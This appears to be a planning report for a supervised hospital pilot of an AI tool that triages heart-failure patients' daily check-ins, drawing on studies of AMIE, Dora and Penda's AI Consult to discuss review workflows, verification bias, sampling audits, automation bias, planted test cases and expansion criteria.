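People who agree to take part tend to differ from those who don't. Only 225 of the 767 eligible patients joined the Dora trial. In Boston, about half the participants were under 50, although people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits in that period. The study required a laptop or desktop computer, which probably put off some older patients. The heart-failure team should compare the ages and recent admissions of patients who join with those of patients who decline.

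### Hours of cover and response times

The tool should take check-ins only when someone is there to act on them. Mo, a chat assistant from the telehealth company Alan, works under a strict version of this rule. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that a general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit a reply or take over the conversation.

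The heart-failure nurse's shift on the queue ends at 8 pm, so closing check-ins at 4 pm gives her at least four hours to deal with the last of them. Each day also needs a named physician and a deputy. When neither is available, the hospital switches the tool off and nurses phone the patients as they did before.

| What happens | First response | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, fainting or breathlessness at rest | The tool tells the patient to call the emergency number and alerts the nurse, who phones within 10 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
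| New or worse breathlessness, or a gain of 2 kg in three days | The nurse phones within two hours | Within four hours |
| An unclear answer, or a weight still missing after a reminder | The nurse phones within four hours | By 8 pm |
| No check-in by noon | The nurse phones by 4 pm | If the nurse is worried or cannot reach the patient |

The nurse phones without waiting for the physician, so that the pilot does not delay help. Response time starts when the patient finishes the check-in. If it started when the nurse opened the case, the case could sit unread all day without counting as late.

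How quickly a clinician should respond to an escalation depends on the illness. *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Higham, Sideri and colleagues, 2026) describes Dora's first months of routine use at two English trusts, where a clinician called flagged patients back within 48 hours. That delay may be acceptable three weeks after routine eye surgery, but a patient with worsening heart failure could need an ambulance by then.

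The pilot also needs a firm rule for unanswered check-ins, since some people don't answer because they are ill. Of the 1,580 eligible patients in Higham and colleagues' study, 222 never picked up and another 145 did not finish the call, leaving 23% without a completed assessment.

### What the reviewer sees and records

Vedadi and colleagues worked with ten physicians to design a review screen for a version of AMIE that collects a patient's history but leaves all medical advice to a doctor. The screen shows the whole conversation, AMIE's structured note and a draft message to the patient side by side. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

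The reviewer's screen has to include the conversation because the summary can be wrong. In one case, AMIE's note missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. In later interviews, physicians said the screen they used gave them too little freedom to escalate care or contact the patient directly. The heart-failure reviewer should be able to phone the patient or send her to hospital from the same screen. He also needs her recent weights, her medicines and discharge letter, the tool's reason for escalating, and the software version.

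For each case, the physician records whether the patient needed a clinician that day, how urgently, and what he or the nurse did about it. He should enter this judgement before he reads the tool's reason for escalating. He also notes any important question the tool failed to ask.

A record that shows only "approved" would hide any changes the physician made. In Vedadi and colleagues' test, physicians accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of cases, but they saw no clinically significant reason to edit it in only 55%. The heart-failure record should therefore separate cases in which the physician agreed with the tool outright from those in which the physician changed the urgency or the advice.

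### Settling disagreements

When the physician disagrees with the tool's output, the physician decides the patient's care. The exception is cancelling an escalation before anyone has spoken to the patient, which should require a second clinician.

One of Dora's patients shows why. The patient had a fragment of the old lens left in the eye and asked Dora about sensitivity to light. Dora flagged the call, but a reviewer on Ufonia's quality assurance team changed the result to "no concerns". The patient later went to hospital with new symptoms. Ufonia has since changed how it trains these reviewers and is adding automated checks.

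Counting the tool's errors is separate from treating the patient and can wait a few days. A second clinician labels each disputed case blind, as in the earlier tests, and without knowing the first physician's view. If the two disagree, a third clinician decides.

The group should also record the cause of each disagreement. In the Dora trial, the software and the supervising ophthalmologist disagreed about 22 of 195 patients, mostly because the software had misunderstood or wrongly transcribed an answer. Replies such as "no, yes" were a particular problem, and a lower threshold would not prevent such errors.

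### Who can stop the pilot

In Boston, a supervising physician had to stop the chat if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or someone else, if AMIE caused the patient serious distress, if the physician saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. The team also planned a pause after the first ten patients, so that staff could read every transcript and check that the supervision was working before recruiting more.

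The heart-failure pilot can adopt this by pausing after ten patients have each used the tool for a week. At any other time, the reviewing physician, the lead nurse or the signatory can stop it at once without asking permission. Only the signatory can restart it, in writing, after seeing what went wrong. The nurses' old call list has to stay up to date throughout, or stopping the tool would leave patients with nobody checking on them.

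| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The tool closes a check-in in which the patient reported chest pain or breathlessness at rest | Stop for all patients at once |
| A patient dies within seven days of a closed check-in | Stop enrolment until two clinicians have reviewed the case |
| A patient has an emergency admission within seven days of a closed check-in | Review by the next working day; stop if the tool should have escalated |
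| The vendor changes the model or its instructions | Stop until the hospital has retested the tool |
| Reviewers find six missed escalations in the first 1,000 check-ins | Stop and reconsider the threshold |

Emergency admissions need a review before anyone decides to stop the pilot, because people with heart failure often return to hospital even with good follow-up. A rule that stopped the pilot after every admission would soon end it.

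The limit of six misses allows for bad luck. At setting A, the hospital expects two misses in 1,000 check-ins, and a tool that good would reach six by chance less than 2% of the time. A tool that misses eight in 1,000 would reach the limit about 80% of the time, but the hospital will only know this if someone looks for the misses.

### The cases nobody reviews

In ten days, the 100 patients complete 1,000 check-ins. At setting A, the tool escalates 116 and closes 884. The physician reads all 116 and finds that 18 patients needed a clinician and 98 did not. This gives him a good measure of over-escalation and a positive predictive value of about 16%.

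The reviewing physician never opened the records of the 884 patients the tool did not escalate, two of whom needed a clinician. Every serious case he has seen is one the tool caught, so its sensitivity would look like 100% to him however many patients it had missed.

Judging tools by their escalations alone can favour the more dangerous one. Suppose a second tool catches only 9 of the 20 serious cases and raises 9 false alarms. The physician would probably prefer it, because half its escalations are correct, compared with 16% at setting A, and there are far fewer to read. But it misses 11 patients instead of two. Researchers who study diagnostic tests call this problem verification bias, because whether they check a case against the truth depends on the test's result.

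One control in the hazard log addressed this, at least for breathlessness, by having a nurse read every closed check-in during the pilot. For 100 patients, that means about 88 records a day, or three hours' work at two minutes each. The physician reviews only the escalations and the nurse reads all the other check-ins, so his review can't replace hers, even if the hospital is short of nurses. If she can't read them all, she should read a sample, and the hospital needs to know how little a small sample can prove.

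### The rule of three

Suppose the nurse reads 300 randomly chosen closed check-ins and finds no missed escalation. The true miss rate could still be above zero, up to the level at which finding no misses in 300 check-ins would be implausible.

Call the true share of misses among closed check-ins *p*. The chance that one random record is not a miss is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* records in a row contain no miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

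(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00, to two decimal places. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a sample of *n* cases contains no events, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 in *n* (the rule of three).

For 300 clean records, the limit is 1%, which allows about 9 misses among the 884 closed check-ins in every 1,000. The tool caught 18 patients, so it may have caught 18 of the 27 who needed help, a sensitivity of 67%. An audit can therefore find no errors even when the tool misses a third of the patients who need help.

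At setting A's real rate of two misses in 884, an audit of 300 records would also be clean about half the time. The nurse would need about 590 clean records to rule out a sensitivity below 80%, and at the same rate, an audit of that size would be clean only about a quarter of the time.

The rule also assumes that the records are independent, which daily check-ins from the same 100 people are not. Misses tend to cluster in a few patients, so reviewers will find none of them if the audit sample happens to leave out those patients' bad days. The sample should cover as many patients as possible, but the uncertainty will still be wider than the formula gives.

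### Looking for the missed cases

A random audit is the simplest remedy and gives the most straightforward estimate. Reading 300 records at two minutes each takes ten hours. But the nurse can judge only what the patient told the tool, not what it failed to ask about. Phoning the patients the same day would reveal more, but 300 ten-minute calls take 50 hours. A sensible compromise is to read all 300 records and phone 50 of those patients, chosen at random.

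Mixing the closed check-ins with escalated ones and hiding the tool's decision also helps, because reviewers who know that the tool cleared every record may expect to find nothing and miss errors.

The hospital can find more misses for the same effort by concentrating on check-ins that almost crossed the threshold. Over 100 days, the pilot produces 10,000 check-ins. The tool closes 8,840 of them, 20 wrongly. Suppose it also gives each check-in a risk score, and the misses are distributed across the scores as follows.

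| Closed check-ins | Number | Misses among them | Records the nurse reads | Each record stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 840 | 15 | 420 | 2 |
| Low score | 8,000 | 5 | 200 | 40 |

She can expect seven or eight misses, all probably just below the threshold. A purely random sample of 620 would contain only one or two. The extra misses are valuable because clinicians can study what went wrong in each.

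The figures then need reweighting. If she finds seven misses just below the threshold, they represent 14 misses. Without reweighting, seven misses in 620 records would give an estimate of about 100 among all the closed check-ins, five times the true number.

The drawback lies in the low-score group. She reads 200 of those records and finds no miss, but by the rule of three as many as 1.5% of the 8,000 could be misses, which is 120 patients. Such a case can arise when speech recognition drops the word "breathless" and the tool scores the patient as perfectly well. Bringing the limit down to 12 would take 2,000 clean records, or about 67 hours of reading. A hospital that mainly wants to improve its threshold should sample heavily near it. If it wants assurance that few patients are being missed, it has to spend most of its time on cases that look uninteresting. (A tool that gives no score can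 still be sampled unevenly, for example by reading more of the check-ins with one-word answers.)

The hospital also has to follow up everyone in the pilot for emergency visits, admissions and deaths, because neither method shows what happened to the patients afterwards. Its own records will not include visits to other hospitals, so someone should also phone each patient or a relative after 30 days. For each patient who had an emergency visit, a clinician reads the check-ins from the week before the visit and decides whether the tool should have escalated any of them. If 30 of the 100 patients have an emergency visit, the clinician has about 210 check-ins to read, which takes seven hours. The phone calls take perhaps another 15 hours.

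Follow-up is good at finding misses that led to serious harm. But it is slow, and it doesn't catch cases where a patient needed a call, didn't get one, and happened to improve anyway. A pilot of this size has the capacity to follow up every patient and conduct an audit, and it should do both.

### Checking everything: the AMIE studies

A hospital can avoid verification bias altogether by having a clinician check every case, as both AMIE studies did.

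In the Boston clinic, one of seven trained physicians watched each chat live through screen sharing, then spoke to the patient on the same video call and corrected any errors. A different clinician saw the patient at the planned appointment. Of 114 people who started, 100 completed the chat, and no supervisor had to stop one. But supervisors intervened three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. None of these counted as a safety stop, so a pilot that reported only stops would omit them. The heart-failure team should therefore log every intervention, however small.

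By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. But after 50 chats, Brodeur and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become slow. They expected only a minimal loss of performance. Judged separately, each model had no stops in about 50 chats, which is compatible with a rate of up to 6%. The change would have voided the heart-failure tool's sign-off.

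The study provides even less evidence about emergencies. Clinic staff had screened out patients who needed emergency care, and nobody in the study went on to need it, so AMIE never had to recognise such a case. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Many of them work for Google, whose parent company provided funding for the study.

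Eight weeks after the appointment, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's output read the charts and settled on a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had attended. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 cases and had it first in 55. The two patients who missed their appointments later saw their own doctors and came to no harm.

Watching every daily check-in live would take too much of a physician's time. If a heart-failure check-in takes five minutes, watching 100 a day would take more than eight hours. Watching only the first ten patients' check-ins during their first week would take less than an hour a day, which is a reasonable use of a physician's time just before the planned pause.

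In guardrailed AMIE, the version that leaves all advice to a doctor, the physician's check comes after the patient interview. During the interview, a second program screens each of AMIE's replies for medical advice before the patient sees it. A physician then reviews every case, including those that look harmless, and approves, edits or withholds the message to the patient. The physician can do this hours after the conversation.

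Vedadi and colleagues tested this arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 written cases. Early-career primary care physicians and a separate group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions as AMIE. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that examiners had listed for each case, compared with 40% for the physicians and 52% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A good clinician would not ask about every listed symptom, but omissions still matter because they leave the reviewing physician with less information.

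Reviewing AMIE's work took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That is a worthwhile saving, but review still takes more than half as long as a consultation. Independent physicians judged the reviewer's final decision appropriate in only half of the cases. Google's own summary, *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), reports that reviewers found the task mentally demanding. It also warns against concluding that AMIE is better than clinicians, because the clinicians had no training in this way of working.

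If a physician approved every closing message from the heart-failure tool, no patient in the pilot would go unchecked. At three minutes a case, reviewing 100 patients would take five hours a day, which the hospital could manage for a few weeks. With 1,000 patients, the reviews would take 50 hours of physician time a day, and the hospital would have little reason to keep using the tool.

### Dora, from supervised trial to routine use

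In Meinert and colleagues' trial, which ran in 2021 and 2022, an ophthalmologist listened live to each of Dora's calls and could take over. The ophthalmologist also judged whether each patient needed further review, without seeing Dora's decisions. The trial therefore has an independent clinical judgment for all 195 completed calls.

| | Ophthalmologist: discharge | Ophthalmologist: review |
|---|---|---|
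| Dora: discharge | 113 | 4 |
| Dora: review | 18 | 60 |

Dora's sensitivity was 60 out of 64, or 94%. If the ophthalmologists had reviewed only the 78 patients Dora flagged, they would have found 60 correct flags and 18 unnecessary ones, but they would not have found the four patients Dora missed. When a clinician phoned those four, none needed further review.

One weakness of the reference standard is that the two ophthalmologists who did all the supervising both list an affiliation with Ufonia, which makes Dora. Hiding Dora's decisions from them reduced the risk of bias, but a hospital running its own pilot should use reviewers with no link to the vendor.

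The trial also followed patients' records for three months, and the results depended heavily on how often patients were examined. At the London trust, where all the patients Dora had cleared came in for some kind of review, a planned visit led to an unexpected change of care for 7 of 37. At Oxford, where about half were seen, a planned visit did so for 3 of 80. Most of the patients whose care changed had a trace of inflammation without symptoms, which doctors often leave untreated, so the London figure doesn't mean that Dora was dangerous there. Oxford's figure is probably lower partly because a smaller share of its patients was seen.

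The same caution applies to Dora's routine use. Higham and colleagues, several of whom work for Ufonia, studied the first seven months at Oxford and at a second trust in Buckinghamshire, in 2022 and 2023. Dora flagged 446 of the 1,213 patients who completed the call and found no concerns in the other 767. Treatment changed for 75 of the flagged patients, a positive predictive value of 17%.

To look for misses, the team searched the records of the 767 patients. Four (0.5%) had an unexpected change in their care within two weeks. The 0.3% in the paper's summary counts only the two who came without an appointment. The team concludes that a "no concerns" result was right 99.5% of the time. But only about 21 of the 767 attended a review in those two weeks, so the team is assuming that the rest were well. That assumption is fairly safe for severe complications, since a patient with a painful red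 eye will usually seek help, but much less safe for mild ones.

Later follow-up revealed a limit that checking the calls would not have shown. The most common reason for an unexpected change of care was swelling at the back of the eye, which typically appears four to six weeks after surgery. Most of these patients had no symptoms when Dora called at three weeks and developed them after stopping their eye drops. Higham and colleagues suggest a second call at six weeks. Timing also affects the workload. In the Dutch study, Wanten and colleagues found that Dora cleared only 41% of patients one week after surgery, compared with 63% at three weeks in England, so a hospital that makes the call earlier should expect many more escalations.

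Dora has now been used in more than 60,000 NHS appointments, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations*, but the trial and the evaluation of routine use together cover about 1,400 completed calls. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review of the field, concludes that the trial's results justify further clinical evaluation but do not show that Dora can replace ordinary follow-up visits everywhere.

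Sevgi and colleagues describe an upcoming trial of Dora in ten languages at Moorfields. Dora's fixed algorithm can use only what patients say, and this input will depend on the new language model's questions and how it processes the replies. Clinicians cannot assume that the earlier error rates still apply, so they will again have to check the patients Dora passes as well as those it flags.

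## How well physicians catch the tool's errors

In the heart-failure pilot, a physician reads every escalation and a nurse reads the check-ins that the tool closes. The hospital counts only the tool errors that they find. If they miss one, the patient gets no help and the pilot's results look better than they should.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement would have differed, makes some oversights likely. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which she fails to act because the software didn't prompt her. Omission is the bigger worry with the heart-failure tool because nobody has a reason to look again at a check-in that was wrongly closed.

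Clinicians were already missing computer errors before language models. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Experiments with planted errors

In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, and only one physician corrected all four.

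Two of the errors amounted to missed escalations. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that one draft ignored urgent signs of a possible blood clot and another treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited, yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the AI's performance.

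The simulation had no group writing replies from scratch, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes the drafts caused. Some physicians might have missed the blood clot even without a draft. For a hospital planning a pilot, the cause matters less than the catch rate, which was about one in three.

A randomised trial in Pakistan did include a comparison group. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the physicians whose recommendations were unaltered, an adjusted difference of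 14 percentage points.

These scores cover all six cases. If the harm was confined to the three cases with faulty advice, the physicians lost about 28 points on those. Training did not prevent the harm, although the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

Experience does more to help physicians catch the tool's errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

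| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A hospital should therefore have its most experienced clinicians do the review and still expect them to miss errors. The ten good suggestions also point to a risk in pilots, where clinicians may come to trust a tool too much if it performs well in the first fortnight.

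### Too many records and too few errors

In these experiments, between about a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong. In the heart-failure pilot, only about one in every 442 check-ins the tool closes should have been escalated. At two minutes a record, the nurse reads for nearly 15 hours, spread over five days, between missed escalations. She is unlikely to read the 400th record as carefully as the first.

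Biro and colleagues similarly suggested that physicians in their simulation may have been less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, since complacency grows as a machine becomes more reliable. If so, improving the tool will tend to make its reviewer less attentive, and physicians might catch fewer than one in three errors from a tool that is nearly always right.

Time pressure probably makes physicians worse at catching the tool's errors, although the evidence is mixed. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists high workload, complex tasks and limited time among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there may have been too few such cases to detect a change. But participants' answers did move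 closer to the AI's wrong ones under time pressure.

### Reviewing only what the tool gathered

Even a rested physician with plenty of time can't see a symptom that the tool never asked about. In the test by Vedadi and colleagues, AMIE failed to ask about more than a third of the warning symptoms on the examiners' lists, and the reviewing physician had no information about those unless the patient volunteered it.

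The quality of the information the tool collects also varies. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients using AI software. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and it did not improve the operators' biopsy decisions. Five patients are too few to draw firm conclusions about the software, but the spread shows how much a result can depend on who supplies the input. In a check-in call, the patient supplies it, and may be tired, hard of hearing or keen to get off the phone.

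Other relevant facts may be in the medical record, which the tool hasn't searched. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff found that AI-drafted replies often missed clinical context (*AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing*, Patient Care Online, July 2026). A reviewer who sees only the message and the draft lacks that context too.

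A hospital can reduce the nurse's load by giving her fewer records to review, but she still won't see a symptom that is missing from a record. Giving her more information about each patient might reveal it, but each record would then take longer to review. Both changes use the same nursing hours, so the hospital has to plan for them together.

### Penda Health: serious alerts left unresolved

At Penda, the Kenyan clinic network, clinicians made the opposite mistake and ignored software that was usually right. AI Consult checks their notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red light. A red alert interrupts clinicians, who must acknowledge it but can leave their decision unchanged. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, which it called the "left in red" rate.

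When the rollout began, this rate was 35% to 40% among clinicians who saw the alerts and about the same among those for whom the tool ran silently, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda's quality team reviewed the red alerts and found them generally sound.

The problem arose partly because the system had become slow and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Its managers coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to help colleagues, and told each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

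Care improved at the same time. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it in the main study period. In the first month, the reduction was 4% and statistically uncertain. Penda changed the software and the coaching together, so the study can't separate their effects. The clinicians with the highest left-in-red rates also slipped back towards the end. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

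Copying Penda's feedback into a supervised pilot would be a mistake. Penda rewarded clinicians for resolving alerts, which usually meant doing what the software suggested. That suits a tool designed to warn clinicians, but a reviewer in a pilot has to notice when the tool is wrong. Ranking reviewers by how often they follow its suggestions would teach them to stop checking for errors.

Independent physicians also found a treatment error in 34% of visits whose treatment check ended in green. The 34% is a rough figure because the physicians did not agree closely about what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), but the absence of an alert was still weak evidence of good treatment.

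A later trial at Penda added no incentives to follow the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Treatment failed about equally often in both groups (2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without), and the adjusted results did not rule out a modest benefit.

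Radiologists can undervalue good advice in the same way. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model outperformed 78% of them, yet AI assistance did not improve their performance on average. The researchers called this automation neglect. A hospital therefore can't correct for automation bias just by telling reviewers to be sceptical, because they may then dismiss accurate warnings.

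### When clinicians did better with AI

In several trials, clinicians performed better with AI than without it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American physicians difficult written cases. Physicians using ordinary reference sources scored 75%. Those who consulted a customised GPT-4 from the start scored 85%, and those who wrote their own answers before consulting it scored 82%. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, AI help raised adjusted diagnostic accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%.

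*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that AI assistance raised pathologists' accuracy overall. By the study's strict definition, pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the AI's mistakes in only 12 observations, or 0.2%.

The AI advice in these studies was usually right and contained no planted errors. If an AI is right in 90% of cases and a physician working alone is right in 75%, a physician who accepts everything the AI suggests will score 90% and catch none of its mistakes. Everett and colleagues' results fit this pattern closely. The AI alone scored 90% according to their abstract and 87% according to their results section. Both figures are higher than the score of either group of physicians using the AI, though not significantly. A rise in average accuracy shows that good advice helps, but it is little evidence of whether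 clinicians can filter out bad advice.

The physicians also had an easier job than the heart-failure reviewers. They had the full history, examination and test results, had to make their own diagnosis, and spent about 11 minutes on each case. A reviewer who approves a finished decision in two minutes has much less reason to think about the case.

*Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening* describes a task closer to reviewing triage. Experts checked how an AI system had sorted mouth lesions and found four high-risk ones it had missed. They could find these because they also checked lesions the AI had not flagged. But they knew the AI's results while they checked, so they may have overlooked others.

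### Why high agreement proves little

Pilot reports often feature concordance, the share of cases in which the reviewing clinician agrees with the tool. Two very different pilots can both report 99% concordance, so the figure is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. In this invented comparison, each reviewer corrects ten of the tool's 1,000 decisions and never overrides a correct one.

| | Good tool, careful reviewer | Weaker tool, passive reviewer |
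|---|---|---|
| Tool's errors in 1,000 cases | 10 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 10 | 10 |
| Concordance | 99% | 99% |
| Errors that reach patients | 0 | 40 |
| Planted errors caught, of 40 | 39 | 8 |

The hospital could tell which pilot it is running only from the last row. It can't fill in that row from real cases, because it learns of the tool's errors from the reviewer and doesn't know how many she missed. With planted cases, staff know in advance the right answer to each case and how many errors there are.

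The hospital can also use this result to correct its error count. The passive reviewer caught 8 of 40 planted errors, or 20%, so the ten real errors she found suggest that there were about 50. This estimate is rough, but it is far more useful than a concordance of 99%. Her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 35%, which would mean between 29 and 95 real errors.

The same correction applies to the rule of three. If a reviewer catches a share *s* of the missed escalations she reads, then after *n* records in which she finds none, the upper limit on the true miss rate becomes:

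*p* ≈ 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*)

If a reviewer who catches one miss in three, as the physicians did in Biro and colleagues' simulation, finds no misses in 300 records, the upper limit on the share of records with a miss is 3% instead of 1%. The heart-failure tool's sensitivity could then be as low as 40%, compared with 67% if the reviewer caught every miss.

### Planting cases in the heart-failure pilot

The nurse reads about 88 closed check-ins a day. Staff could add 40 planted ones over 100 days. They would take old check-ins from patients who clinicians agreed had needed a same-day call, change the names and dates, and show them as closed. Some should be subtle, such as a patient who says she feels fine while her weight climbs steadily. For the physician, who sees only escalations, a planted case could be an emergency that the tool appears to have labelled routine.

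Reviewers should know from the start that planted cases exist, but not when to expect them. The software has to reveal each one as soon as the nurse flags it or finishes her list, so that she doesn't try to phone a patient who doesn't exist. Planted cases also have to stay out of medical records and the pilot's safety figures.

The hospital should also watch for overcorrection. A nurse who reopens every check-in will catch all 40 planted errors, but the tool will then save no work. Her catch rate is therefore useful only when considered alongside the number of correctly closed check-ins she reopens.

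Staff can practice catching the tool's errors before the pilot. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI in Patient Portal* argues for testing AI message tools in an isolated inbox to avoid endangering patients. But people who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so a good score in practice doesn't replace planted cases in the daily queue.

These cases are mainly for measuring how well reviewers catch errors. They may also keep reviewers alert, but the experiments with planted errors did not test that.

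### Other ways to strengthen the review

In the pilot protocol, the physician records a judgement before reading the tool's reason for escalating. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who consulted the AI from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered before consulting it. But the AI was usually right, so deferring to it tended to raise scores, and the trial doesn't show which order is better for catching errors.

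The better argument for having physicians decide before they see the AI's result is that it leaves a record. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* advises keeping the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the initial answers of physicians who decided first revealed 12 cases in which their score for diagnosis and next steps fell after they consulted the AI, along with 52 in which it rose.

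Having reviewers decide before they see the tool's decision works only if they can't guess what it was, which is another reason to mix closed check-ins with escalated ones.

A tool's explanations are a poor substitute for independent judgement. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

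A warning from other models may work better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others. Half the advice was wrong, so the light had plenty of errors to detect. It also won't help when all the models make the same mistake.

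If a second reader is added and each reader independently misses two thirds of the tool's errors, about 44% of the errors will get past both. In practice more will, because both readers see the same transcript and find the same cases hard. The hospital also needs a way to resolve their disagreements. In the first Penda study, two physicians rated about a quarter of the reviewed visits, and in a third of those their treatment scores differed by more than one point on a five-point scale. A second reader is most useful on a random sample that includes cases where the first reader agreed with the tool, since reading only disputed cases would miss the errors that the first reader and the tool share.

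The evidence for capping cases per hour is indirect. It comes from research on workload and time pressure, and doesn't establish a specific limit. The hospital can find its own by comparing how many planted errors the nurse catches at 20 records an hour and at 30. It should also check the end of her shift separately. If she catches most of the errors at 9 am but few at 4 pm, she needs shorter sessions.

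The physicians who helped Vedadi and colleagues design AMIE's review screen asked for the original conversation as well as the summary, so they could check one against the other. But Stutz and Harris report that AMIE's notes were wordier than the clinicians' and took longer to review. So the heart-failure screen should show the recent weights, medicines and the patient's own words at the top, with the rest one click away. The audit's phone calls to patients are still necessary, however full the record is.

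## Criteria for expanding beyond the pilot group

The protocol that the signatory approves before the first patient joins should set the expansion criteria, which are the results the tool must reach before more patients can use it. After 100 days, the heart-failure pilot will have produced about 10,000 check-ins, a count of missed escalations and a measure of how many planted errors the reviewers caught, and someone will have to decide whether to extend the tool to 1,000 patients. The criteria should be set early because by then the vendor will want a bigger contract and ward managers will want their nurses back, and neither is a good reason to accept a weak result.

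### What the criteria should contain

The figures for the heart-failure tool are again invented.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Serious misses | No closed check-in in which the patient reported chest pain, fainting or breathlessness at rest. For all same-day cases, sensitivity above 80% even at the lower end of its 95% range |
| Concordance | Reviewers catch at least 32 of 40 planted errors and agree with the tool in at least 88% of real cases |
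| Response times | Nurses phone 95% of patients within the time the protocol allows |
| Patient groups | At least 30 serious cases in each group that will join, with at least 80% of them caught; nurses keep following everyone else |
| Patient outcomes | Two clinicians find no death or emergency admission that an earlier call would probably have prevented |
| Staffing | The rota can handle 136 escalations a day, because 1,000 patients will produce 116 on average and about 20 more on a bad day |
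| Decision | The signatory decides in writing, on a date fixed before the pilot |

The tool has to meet every requirement before the pilot expands. Making phone calls promptly can't make up for missing a patient's chest pain, so staff should not average the results into a single score. If the tool fails one requirement, the pilot stays at its current size while staff fix the cause and collect new results.

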